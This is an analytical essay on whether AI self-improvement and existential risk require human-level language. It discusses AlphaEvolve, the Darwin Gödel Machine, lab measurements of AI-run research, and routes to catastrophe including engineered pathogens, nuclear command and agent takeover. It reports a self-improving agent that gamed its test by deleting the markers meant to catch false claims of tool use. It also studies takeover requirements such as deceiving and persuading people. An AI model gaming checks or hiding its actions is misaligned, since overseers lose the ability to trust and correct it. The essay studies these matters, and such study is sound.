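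Landgrebe and Smith can therefore still say that no machine has met their full standard. But the more that standard depends on interpreting pauses and glances, the less relevant it is to self-improvement. The knowledge argument requires a machine to read research papers, which it could do even if it misjudged every pause in a conversation. Pauses might matter more to the resistance argument, which concerns predicting what people will do, although a machine could learn a lot about people's plans from their emails.

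The publisher says the second edition's core argument is unchanged, and the book keeps a chapter called "Why machines will not master human language". According to NCOR's *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, a page from an ontology research centre, the new edition shows how the arguments apply to large language models such as ChatGPT. The authors also added material on practical intelligence, the know-how people use without being aware of it, and they say no training data for it could ever exist.

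In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith discuss the models' test scores. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming test. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. It also found that several companies' models could reproduce some of the reference solutions, which suggests that the models had seen those solutions in training. When a newer test using private code came out, leading models scored about 23% on it, compared with over 70% on the old one. Landgrebe and Smith admit that the newer test is also harder, and that a bad test cannot show that an ability is absent. They are right on both points, so the scores do not strengthen their claim that machines will never master language.

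Landgrebe and Smith also predict that machines will fail if testers keep writing new questions and withhold them from training. Their reason is that machines cannot cope with sequences of words that are absent from their training material. Taken literally, this is already false. If a writer has ten sensible choices for each word of a 20-word sentence, there are 10²⁰ possible sentences. A training set of half a trillion words, like GPT-3's, could contain at most one in 200 million of them, so nearly every long sentence that people type is new to the model. Landgrebe and Smith presumably mean a deeper kind of novelty. But they also report that models make measurable, if more modest, progress on tests designed to exclude training material, and they would need to say how much progress would count against their prediction.

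### From no general intelligence to no danger

Suppose that steps 1 to 5 are sound after all. In the terms of the earlier formula, human-level language then never arrives, so P(L) is zero and

P(R) = P(R|not L)

If machines never master language, any remaining risk comes from machines without human-level language. We cannot infer the size of that risk from anything about ergodicity or complex systems. Step 6 reaches its reassuring conclusion only by assuming that a machine must have general intelligence to be dangerous, which is close to assuming the risk claim.

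Ragnar Fjelland, a retired professor at the University of Bergen, disputes this step but accepts the rest of the argument. Fjelland (2024), in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence, but may still rule the world*, agrees that AGI is impossible but doubts that anyone needs general intelligence to rule, citing the politicians of the past decade. He worries about what computers do to people through propaganda, surveillance and the loss of skills that people stop practising. He says he does not mean "rule" literally, and he expects no robot revolt.

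One of his examples is the passenger ship *Royal Majesty*, which left Bermuda for Boston in 1995 with modern automatic navigation. About an hour into the voyage, its GPS antenna came out of position and the ship began to drift off course. The crew trusted the equipment so completely that they sailed on for about thirty hours, and an officer did not report failing to see an important buoy. The ship ran onto a sandbank. Landgrebe and Smith also argue for calm on the grounds that machines will never have a will of their own, but the navigation system contributed to this accident without a will or anything like human-level language.

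Nobody was hurt on the *Royal Majesty*, and none of Fjelland's other examples comes near extinction. A permanent loss of human influence over the future would count as an existential catastrophe, but he doesn't argue that the decline he describes would be permanent. His paper therefore refutes the book's subtitle but not the risk claim. He seems to largely agree, since he says the authors could fix the defect by changing the title and removing the subtitle and the last page.

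Landgrebe and Smith leave a larger gap in their argument by accepting that narrow AI can outperform people wherever a machine can score the results automatically, as in Go. Parts of AI research can be scored this way, which is how AlphaTensor and AlphaDev found better algorithms without using language. They stress that engineers still have to choose the score. This does limit what such programs can do alone, but it doesn't protect people if the engineers choose badly or want to do harm.

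Astral Codex Ten's reviewer suggests that because people often build things they don't fully understand, the complexity of intelligent systems may not prevent anyone from building them, but it may prevent anyone from proving that they are safe. Landgrebe and Smith would reply that nobody can build such a system, but that reply depends on step 4, for which they have no proof.

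## 2023 to 2026: language models doing AI research

By 2026, a language model was writing most of the code that one leading AI company put into use. No program without language has taken over a comparable share of AI research, so this is the best evidence that recursive self-improvement requires language. But we would see the same result if language were just the easiest way to automate research, because researchers have written down so much of what they know. To tell these two explanations apart, we need to see which parts of the work use language and what it adds to them.

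### Where language enters a research cycle

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) divides AI research into six phases, following a classification by the research group Epoch AI. In an invented example, a researcher wants to know whether a network that recognises plant diseases learns faster if it is trained on the clearest photographs first. She works with an AI agent, here a language model that can run programs and act on the results.

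| Phase | In the example | Ordinary language |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | She picks this question over ten others | Yes: she reads papers and talks to colleagues |
| Design | She and the agent plan two training runs | Yes: they write the plan down |
| Build | The agent writes the code | Partly: it gets instructions in English and produces code |
| Run | Computers train both networks and measure their errors | No |
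| Analyse | The agent compares the errors and explains any surprise | Partly: comparing is arithmetic, but explaining may take background reading |
| Communicate | The agent writes a report | Yes, if a person will read it |

Much of the language in this cycle is there because people take part in it. Researchers use English to tell the agent what they want, and the agent reports in English so that they can check its work. If machines did everything, they might exchange only code and measurements. Language would be harder to remove from learning what other researchers have already tried and from working out why an experiment went wrong when the numbers alone don't explain it.

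CORE-Bench comes close to measuring the first of these. A model gets a published paper's code and data and has to reproduce its findings. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly perfect scores fifteen months later. But these scores are weaker evidence about reading than they first appear, because the test supplies the code and the model doesn't have to rebuild a method from a written description.

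An incident at the company is a better example of the second. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude, Anthropic's language model, some text and access to the computers, and it tested one setting after another until it found an obscure debugging option that caused the crashes. This took about two hours instead of two or three days. A program without language could also test settings one by one if someone gave it the list. But software has a huge number of settings, and their names, manuals and error messages are written for people, so a machine that can read them can better choose which settings to test first.

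### AlphaEvolve

AlphaTensor and similar programs repeatedly propose variants, score them and keep the best. DeepMind showed in 2023 that a language model could propose the variants. Its system, FunSearch, looked for large sets of points in a special kind of eight-dimensional grid, with no three points on a line. The largest set known before then had 496 points, and FunSearch wrote a short program that built one with 512.

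AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, applies the same idea to longer programs and more kinds of problem:

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a second program that scores the results.
2. AlphaEvolve picks a program from its store, along with a few others that did well, and puts their code and scores into a prompt with written instructions.
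3. Google's Gemini language models reply with changes to the code. A fast model supplies many suggestions and a stronger one supplies fewer, better ones.
4. A computer runs each changed program and scores it.
5. AlphaEvolve stores the promising programs, keeping some variety among them so that the search doesn't settle on one approach too early, and goes back to step 2.

The first three steps use language. The fourth is an ordinary program that catches the models' mistakes. If Gemini suggests something that sounds clever but doesn't work, the suggestion gets a poor score and is discarded.

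DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about three-quarters of them and beat it on about a fifth. It also found a rule for assigning jobs to Google's computers that recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

AlphaEvolve made a piece of code used in training Gemini 23% faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. Since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, it helped build its own successor. This is a real self-improvement loop, but a weak one. Ten such gains in a row would shorten training by less than 10%, and DeepMind described the gains as moderate and said that each cycle takes months. Faster training also doesn't make Gemini better at finding the next speedup unless someone uses the saved computing power to train a stronger model.

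### The same problem with and without a language model

AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve both searched for ways to multiply 4 × 4 matrices with fewer multiplications. Only AlphaEvolve uses a language model, so the two allow a rare comparison between searches with and without one. Whether a method is valid depends on the kind of numbers in the matrices.

| Numbers in the matrices | Strassen's method used twice | AlphaTensor | AlphaEvolve |
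|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0 | 49 | 47 | no result reported |
| Ordinary real numbers | 49 | 49 | 48, in a version that mathematicians derived later |
| Complex numbers | 49 | not searched | 48 |

AlphaEvolve's method used complex numbers, which include the square root of −1, even when the matrices to be multiplied contained only real numbers. This was a drawback because multiplying two complex numbers usually takes at least three ordinary multiplications. Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic soon transformed the method into one that uses only fractions and whole numbers. When applied at all six levels of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it needs about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method.

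On ordinary numbers, AlphaEvolve's search, which used a language model, led to a better method than AlphaTensor's, which did not. Language doesn't explain all of the improvement, because AlphaTensor could build its methods only from a few small whole numbers and so could not have found AlphaEvolve's answer however long it ran. AlphaEvolve also came almost three years later.

The language models' contribution was also indirect. DeepMind gave AlphaEvolve a standard program that starts with random numbers and gradually adjusts them until they form a correct method for multiplying matrices. Gemini rewrote that program rather than proposing methods itself, and the improved program then found a method that uses 48 multiplications by arithmetic alone. Gemini made the kind of changes a good programmer makes when a search keeps getting stuck, such as changing how it starts or adding a little noise.

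The language model fairly clearly saved specialists work. They had built a lot of knowledge about matrix multiplication into AlphaTensor by hand. For AlphaEvolve, people had to supply only a starting program and a way to score the results, because Gemini had already learned a lot about numerical search from what people had written. When DeepMind left most of the background information out of the prompts, AlphaEvolve did worse.

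People can supply the same kind of knowledge without a language model. AlphaTensor had found a way to multiply 5 × 5 matrices using 96 multiplications, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Within days of its publication, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer reduced that to 95, using a simple search that starts from a known method and keeps making small changes that leave it correct. Their search used no language model, but they had read the AlphaTensor paper themselves. For this problem at least, the language model replaced some of the people who would otherwise have had to do the reading.

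### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Unlike AlphaEvolve, which improves whatever program its users give it, the Darwin Gödel Machine improves itself. Researchers at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI introduced it in May 2025 and named it after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. It accepts changes that score well in tests, whereas Schmidhuber's design required proof that a change was an improvement.

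It starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and a small program that lets the model edit files and run commands. It then repeats these steps:

1. It picks an agent from an archive of all the working agents so far, favouring those that score well and those that have few descendants.
2. A language model examines records of that agent's failures on a programming test and suggests an improvement.
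3. The agent changes its own code accordingly, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent takes the test. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if its score is worse than its parent's.

Some of the best agents descended from weaker ones that had been kept. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. On a second test, which covered several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, and had learned to produce several solutions and choose among them.

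The researchers also ran a version in which the first agent made all the changes, so improved agents never worked on their successors, and this version improved less. This comparison matters more than the headline scores because it suggests that the agents were getting better at making improvements as well as at solving problems. VeLO, the learned optimiser, had failed to get better at making improvements because its practice tasks were too different from training another optimiser. An agent that rewrites its own code is doing roughly what the programming test measures, so practice on one helps with the other.

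The Darwin Gödel Machine is therefore a better example of recursive self-improvement than anything from the language-free programs, except perhaps the small optimisers that trained one another. However, its agents changed only the program around the language model, and the model itself stayed the same in all 80 rounds. At some point, further improvement would require a better model.

People also chose the tests, and the agents sometimes exploited them. In one experiment, researchers wanted to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools, and they detected such claims with special markers in the records. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers. A person noticed, but a system running without people would have kept that agent as a success and built on it.

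### What the laboratories measure

Anthropic and OpenAI have published the most detailed figures on how much of their own research is done by AI. Both companies chose what to measure, and in several cases they used an AI to judge the results. Outsiders have so far had little chance to check the numbers.

According to Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. The figure covers lines that went into production and that the company can trace to Claude. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines and not their quality.

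Even a real eightfold speedup in coding would speed up research by much less. Suppose coding once took 40% of a project's time. If it now takes an eighth as long, the project still needs the other 60% plus 5% for coding, or 65% of the original time, so it finishes about 1.5 times as fast. If coding took no time at all, the project would still finish only about 1.7 times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it, because its engineers now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it.

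Anthropic's largest gains are on tasks with a fixed goal and a clear score. Whenever it releases a model, it asks the model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the gain depends on how inefficient the original code was, and it warns against reading the gain as a speed-up in real training.

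In a more ambitious experiment, a team of AI agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Methods were scored on a scale from 0%, where the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, to 100%, where it did as well as a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring. The agents' method also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

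Choosing what to do next is harder to score. Anthropic took 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see the outcome, judged whether the researcher or the model had the better idea. It chose the best model's idea 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

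That comparison favours the model, as Anthropic acknowledges, because it uses only moments when the researcher did badly. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If the 64% and 20% figures are accurate, the model would come out ahead overall only when more than two-thirds of a researcher's decisions were weak.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that the scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL4 Claude "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at this level rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work. Mint's *AI's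 role in building AI surging?* adds that Anthropic based the index on internal documents such as Slack messages, and that an AL5 system would have to identify a problem, decide how to address it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it. Claude did not reach AL5 in any area Anthropic measured.

The index measures how work is divided between people and AI, not how fast research advances. A company could let AI lead a quarter of its tasks and see little change in its pace if the other three-quarters limited how fast it could go.

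In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", its term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August its agents ran for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person worked. This figure measures effort, so time an agent spends on a bad idea counts as much as time that leads to a finding. Better evidence that the agents are useful is that several teams reported fewer researchers coming to them for help with experiments, and one team stopped offering help sessions.

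The agents still need a lot of supervision. When they successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half of those tasks required at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was planning at the highest level. OpenAI says people set priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to enlarge a system or pause it. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

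METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion. METR had seen some unpublished material, and it thought that a survey of how staff used the models provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the small sample and the framing of the questions. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that Anthropic now plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to that of its own employees. Until the evaluators publish their findings, the figures are best read as evidence of a strong trend whose exact size is uncertain.

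### Whether the improvement sustains itself

None of these measures shows that the process could keep going by itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes feedback loops from self-sustaining acceleration, which people often confuse. A feedback loop exists whenever a system's output becomes one of its later inputs. The paper argues that most technologies have such loops and that AI has had them for a long time. Self-sustaining acceleration is much rarer, and occurs when AI systems can make progress accelerate without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour and computing power.

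To detect a self-sustaining acceleration, one would have to hold the number of researchers and computers steady and see whether progress still sped up, but AI companies are increasing both. OpenAI reports that each of its active experimenters ran more experiments in August 2026 than at any time since it began counting in January 2025, but also that its computing power had grown significantly since 2025. If a laboratory doubles its computers and its researchers run twice as many experiments, AI agents may have contributed nothing to the increase. Even full automation wouldn't prove that the acceleration was self-sustaining, because a laboratory without any people could still slow down if each new idea took more work to find than the last.

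The definition also lets people stay involved, as long as the amount of human labour doesn't grow. A fixed staff of a thousand researchers could keep reading papers and setting goals indefinitely while machines without language did the rest, and if progress kept speeding up, the acceleration would count as self-sustaining. Defenders of the improvement claim would have to exclude this case, as Jilk does by ruling out human help, or argue, with some support from Amdahl's law, that the researchers would soon become the bottleneck.

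In November 2025, El Louadi wrote in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that nobody had ever observed sustained, open-ended and autonomous self-improvement. He said that every attempt had levelled off after one or two cycles of modest gains, and that people, not models, had come up with every major new design since 2023. The first claim still holds, but the claim about levelling off was already too strong, because the Darwin Gödel Machine's gains continued well beyond two cycles.

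El Louadi also argued that returns on research were falling. Annual spending had risen from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, had dropped from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But MMLU scores cannot exceed 100, so gains of 16 points a year could not have lasted long. Gains have grown on a measure that has no maximum, the length of software task that a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long a person would need. METR's estimates, cited by Anthropic, were about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for a model released a year later and 12 hours for one released a year after that. El Louadi's stronger argument is that rising spending is itself a sign that people still drive the progress.

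There is little evidence from outside the companies. Conitzer, writing in November 2026, thinks there is less direct evidence for recursive self-improvement than for the danger AI poses to computer security, which is beyond dispute after a series of hacking incidents. He had an AI train a small language model and then asked it to improve the result. It tried and evaluated many changes, apparently with some success. He thought that with far more computing power, a few good algorithmic ideas might be enough for an AI to train something better than itself, though his experiment could not show this.

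By any of these accounts, human-level scores on language tests came years before a self-sustaining process, if one comes at all. More than five and a half years after machines passed the human score on SuperGLUE, both companies still said that people set the direction of their research. Models lacked something besides language, and METR's figures suggest that for some of that time it was the ability to carry out long tasks. Claude Opus 3 could already converse fluently in March 2024 but managed only four-minute tasks. Over the next two years, the length of task that models could handle grew about 180-fold, which improved conversation can hardly explain. The later models were much better at keeping a long piece of work on course, checking it and recovering from mistakes.

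### A requirement or the cheapest route

Defenders of the improvement claim find their best argument in the history of the language-free programs. Whenever one reached its limit, people had to choose what to try next. Language models have now begun to do some of that work. Anthropic's agents proposed their own hypotheses about weak supervisors, and Gemini rewrote a search instead of just running it. It is hard to believe they could have done this without what they learned from text, and no language-free system has done anything similar across so many subjects.

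The weakness of this argument is that nobody has invested comparably in the alternatives. Companies spent enormous sums on language models, which customers would pay for, and then used them for research as well. The success of these models doesn't show whether programs that learn from code, measurements and simulations would be doing a good deal of AI research by now if companies had spent as much on them.

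Language models' strengths and weaknesses also fit poorly with the strict claim. Their largest lead over people is in rewriting code, timing it and trying again, which a search without language can also do in principle. They are weakest at judging which questions are worth asking, where one might expect reading to help most. They have read far more papers than any researcher but still lack a good researcher's judgement. A defender can reasonably reply that language may be necessary for judgement without being sufficient, and that experienced researchers rarely write down how they choose a problem. But the second reply implies that some of the most important knowledge isn't in text, so models can learn less of it by reading than the knowledge argument assumes.

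Anthropic doubts that judgement matters as much as people think. It argues that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart, and that most progress in between comes from enlarging something, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If that is right, a machine could make much of this progress with little judgement, and perhaps with little language, since the work mostly involves code and numbers.

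An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers would train one model on text and code, and another on code, experimental records and formal proofs with the ordinary language removed, using the same computing power for each. Then they would give both models the same research problems. Removing the language would be difficult, because even code is full of English in its comments and in names like "learning_rate". If the second model did as well as the first, few people would still believe that research requires human-level language. If it did much worse on everything except problems with a ready-made score, the improvement claim would have much stronger support than it has now. But a company that already has a working language model has little reason to pay for the test.

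On present evidence, only systems built on language have come this far in doing AI research. Anyone who wants to automate research soon therefore needs language in practice, though the evidence doesn't rule out other approaches.

### Introspection as a rival precondition

Some researchers think the decisive requirement for recursive self-improvement is introspection rather than human-level language. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) argue in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that a system can keep improving itself without human help only if it can simulate its own workings and use the result to decide what to change. They call this the introspection threshold.

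They got the idea from John von Neumann, who wondered in the 1940s how a machine could build another as complex as itself. Machine tools usually make things simpler than themselves, while living things sometimes have more complex descendants. Von Neumann suspected that machines below a critical size could only build simpler machines, but that larger ones could build machines as complex as themselves or more so. His design for a self-reproducing machine had a part that builds whatever a blueprint describes, a part that copies blueprints without interpreting them, a controller, and a blueprint of all three. The controller directs the other parts to copy the blueprint and build a new machine from it, then gives the new machine the copy. The machine needs the blueprint so that it doesn't have to examine itself while running, and the copier so that its offspring can reproduce too.

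A computer program can do something similar. A "quine" is a program that prints its own complete code without reading it from a file. It stores a template of itself and fills the template's gap with the template. The logician Stephen Kleene proved a more general result in 1938. For any computable procedure f that turns programs into programs, there is some program e that behaves exactly like its own altered version:

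φₑ ≃ φ_f(e)

Here φₑ is what program e does when it runs. In effect, a program can access its own full description and do anything computable with it. Zhang and colleagues use this to define a self-improving program in which f has three stages. The first runs the program's own code in a simulation for a limited number of steps, the second scores the result, and the third rewrites the code in response. The rewritten program then repeats the process on itself, and so on.

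One paper proves that a self-contained program that can deliberately change any part of itself must contain a working body and a description of that body. It finds only fragments of this structure in language models. Models have some idea of what they know, but the evidence conflicts on whether they know themselves better than an outsider could. In one experiment, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on that behaviour. In another, covering 21 models, a model had no such advantage. When a model writes that it is uncertain, it may only be repeating how people write when uncertain. Models also often fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse.

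This threshold has little to do with language. A quine, a program that prints its own source code, contains no English, and a program could have a perfect description of itself without understanding anything people say. A fluent model can also talk at length about its own thinking without having access to it. If Zhang and colleagues are right, human-level language is the wrong ability to watch for as a warning, and a language test may even mislead people, because convincing talk about oneself is easy to mistake for self-knowledge.

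Their theorem covers much less than their conjecture, though. It applies to a program that can change every part of itself, and a system may improve a great deal without being able to do that. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its scores on both tests without changing its language model. A system also doesn't have to modify itself to build a better successor. Engineers train a new model by writing a training program, choosing data and letting the computer adjust billions of numbers. They don't need to understand what each number does, and an AI could work in the same way.

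Zhang and colleagues point out that a model's internal numbers would never fit into the text it can consider at once, but they accept that a system's description of itself need not list every number. The training program and a record of the data might serve as the blueprint, and an agent can read those. If so, a laboratory could supply much of the missing access by giving its agents permission to use the files, which would be more a security decision than a scientific breakthrough.

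Their argument fits the evidence best on evaluation. They observe that today's systems rely on scores that people designed, and that systems which judge their own work tend to level off within a few rounds. AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine avoid this by running the code, but that works only where a computer can check the answer. When the check is imperfect, things can go wrong quickly, as they did with the agent that deleted the markers. A related problem is model collapse, the gradual loss of variety that can occur when developers train each new generation of models on text that earlier models wrote. Selecting the text carefully should reduce it, but a person or a system still has to judge which text to keep.

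To judge for itself whether it had really improved, a machine would need a goal that still made sense after the original test stopped being useful. Reading might help it learn what people hoped the test would measure. Introspection might also help, because a system that could identify why it scored well could detect when it had only found a loophole. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic claims to have such a machine. Computing power could still limit what it achieved, because it would have to wait for experiments to finish, however well it judged them.

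## 2026: whether AI could cause catastrophe without human-level language

A machine that never improves itself might still do irreparable harm. Jilk set such dangers aside when he argued that an intelligence explosion requires language, so even if he is right, the claim that existential risk requires human-level language could be false. One way to test that claim is to ask which of the proposed routes to catastrophe would still be possible if no machine had human-level language.

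A route to catastrophe may require language from the machine, for example to deceive a guard, or from the people using it, for example to read a manual. The risk claim is only about the machine's language, so it would be false if people ended humanity with a program that couldn't read a sentence, even if the people themselves had to read to do it.

To be existential, the harm also has to be permanent. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic rather than existential if it affects about a tenth of the world's population but allows for eventual recovery. One of their examples is the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe's population. A tenth of the world's population is now about 800 million people. A machine without language could cause a disaster on that scale, and the claim that existential risk requires human-level language could still be true.

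### Biological design models

Biological design models learn from biological data and help people design proteins, genes and other parts of living things. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, Sandbrink (2023) suggested that language models would mainly let more people do what specialists can already do, while design models would increase the harm specialists could do. In his worst case, someone uses a design model to make a disease far worse than any natural one, perhaps bad enough to threaten humanity's existence.

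Biologists call some of these programs "genomic language models" because they are trained to predict DNA sequences, much as a chatbot's network is trained to predict text. They can't hold a conversation. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes one called Evo 2, which was trained on about nine trillion units of DNA. Researchers used Evo 2 and its predecessor to design complete viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of them worked in the laboratory. A machine can therefore design a working virus without human-level language.

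That result falls far short of a catastrophe. The same review found no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen and experiments confirmed that it worked. Designing a gene, producing a viable organism and producing a dangerous one are separate achievements, and a dangerous organism would need several further properties at once. Sandbrink thought an attack with a designed disease was unlikely, because very few people would want to carry one out and it would take a lot of skill, time and resources even with AI. He called many of the risks in his paper speculative.

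In this route, people do the work that requires language, as they choose the aim, read the research, run the laboratory and interpret the results. Trained biologists could do this before chatbots existed, so the route doesn't depend on a machine that can talk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, quotes one who thinks biology models will pose massive risks if they advance, though that is a single anonymous opinion.

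Whether the result could be existential is much less certain. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, describes how his team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. His team still judged that an engineered pandemic could plausibly cause extinction, but that this would be immensely difficult because some communities would isolate themselves. Human attackers would probably also have to survive the disease themselves to complete the extinction.

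Vermeer considers only extinction. A collapse of civilisation with no recovery would also be an existential catastrophe, but Grey and Segerie mention an argument that this is extremely improbable.

To see how these doubts affect the risk claim, suppose, with invented figures, that machines never master language but there is still a 2% chance this century of a catastrophe involving biological design models, and that one such catastrophe in 200 would be permanent. P(R|not L) is then at least 0.01%, or one in 10,000. The strict claim would be false, but someone who relied on it would underestimate the existential risk only slightly. Their error would be much larger if they also assumed that AI without language couldn't cause ordinary catastrophes.

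### Weapons and nuclear command

A program that detects missiles in satellite images doesn't need ordinary language. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. If the Soviet Union had connected that system directly to its own missiles, the false alarm could have started a nuclear war.

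RAND researchers concluded in 2025 that AI was unlikely to cause a major war directly, because leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear deterrence discourages attacks, and institutions and human oversight provide further protection. This conclusion is less reassuring if governments let machines make the decisions, since that would remove human oversight, one of the safeguards RAND relies on.

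Even if the safeguards failed and AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, Vermeer thinks the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably not kill everyone. People live in too many places, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. This route requires no language, but a catastrophe with survivors would refute the risk claim only if they or their descendants could never recover.

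The Existential Risk Observatory replied to Vermeer in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. The reply points out that RAND's full report treats two other nuclear dangers as serious: AI might gain unauthorised control of nuclear systems, or someone might use it to deceive the people who have authority over the weapons. Such deception usually depends on language, so a machine that can write convincing messages adds a danger that a faulty sensor does not.

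Weapons could also do permanent damage without a war by making a totalitarian regime impossible to remove, which Grey and Segerie count as an existential catastrophe. Rulers have always depended on soldiers and police, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. A ruler with cameras that recognise faces and drones that attack on command would depend on fewer people. These machines would not need human-level language, because they would only have to see, follow and aim, and the ruler and a small staff would do any work that required language.

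Defenders of the risk claim would probably find this route the hardest to dismiss, because it doesn't require killing the whole population. The main doubt is whether such a regime could last forever. Drones need factories and engineers, and rulers die and their successors quarrel. If the machines had no language, the ruler would also need many people to listen to conversations, read reports and run the ministries, and any of them might join a plot. The regime could begin without language in its machines, but machines with human-level language could replace much of that staff, which would make the regime harder to overthrow.

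### Dependence on systems nobody can switch off

People might also lose control gradually, with no attack or accident. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a future in which humanity survives and perhaps prospers but has permanently lost its influence over civilisation's direction. They stress that this could happen without AI surpassing people at everything. Fairly limited systems can be hard to control if people use them widely enough or connect them to important decisions.

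Suppose a country lets programs that work only with numbers balance its electricity grid, schedule its trains and manage its food warehouses. They do the job so well that nobody trains replacements for the engineers who used to do it. After 30 years, people can't switch the programs off without causing hunger and blackouts, so they leave them running even though the programs don't resist being switched off. This is a larger version of Fjelland's worry about skills that people stop practising.

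This kind of dependence is dangerous, but the people in the example still govern themselves. They rely on the programs much as they rely on bridges, and they could train new engineers and replace one program at a time. Sienicki and Sienicki say that handing over tasks does not by itself permanently disempower people, who may keep the right to decide, the means to replace the system and institutions that can change the arrangement. Disempowerment would be permanent only if all of these failed for good.

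To replace people in governing, machines would probably need to understand what people write and say. A country sets its long-term direction through laws, court rulings, budgets and schools, which all depend on language, so it is hard to see how a system without language could take over that role alone. Programs without language could still make a society fragile, and competition could stop any one company from giving them up.

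### Takeover by an agent

The risk claim has its best support in the case that people usually imagine, in which an AI agent pursues its own ends against humanity. Vermeer's team concluded that such an agent would need four things to cause extinction:

- an objective that involves causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or factories;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it is doing for long enough;
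- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it.

Vermeer thinks the attempt would fail if any of these were missing. If he is right about the third, an agent that is poor at language would almost certainly fail. Jilk reaches a similar conclusion in his resistance argument, because he thinks a machine must understand people to stop them from interfering.

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, adds a technical reason. An AI trying to invent and use advanced nanotechnology might have to read scientific papers, interpret experiments and predict human behavior. In the 2011 forum example, an AI used nanotechnology without ever processing language, and nobody explained where its knowledge came from. McAleese says only that the AI "might" need these abilities, so this casts doubt on the example without proving it impossible.

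The Existential Risk Observatory objects that Vermeer sets the bar too high, because those who seize power seldom kill all their subjects. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01% of the country's 9 million people. An AI that took control this way could cause extinction later, by any means and over any length of time.

This is a good objection to the focus on killing, but it makes language more important. The Dutch surrendered to an enemy that could state its demands, and German officials then governed them by giving orders. A machine that couldn't communicate might terrify people, but it would struggle to tell them what to do. The Observatory also expects an AI to manipulate what people believe and to hire them for tasks, both of which require language. The Dutch example is also weak because the occupation ended after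 five years, and a takeover is existential only if people can never reverse it.

This doesn't rule out a takeover by an agent without language, which might spread through computer networks using code alone or work with people who spoke on its behalf. But these writers don't describe a takeover in which the agent understands people poorly and still keeps control.

### Persuasion

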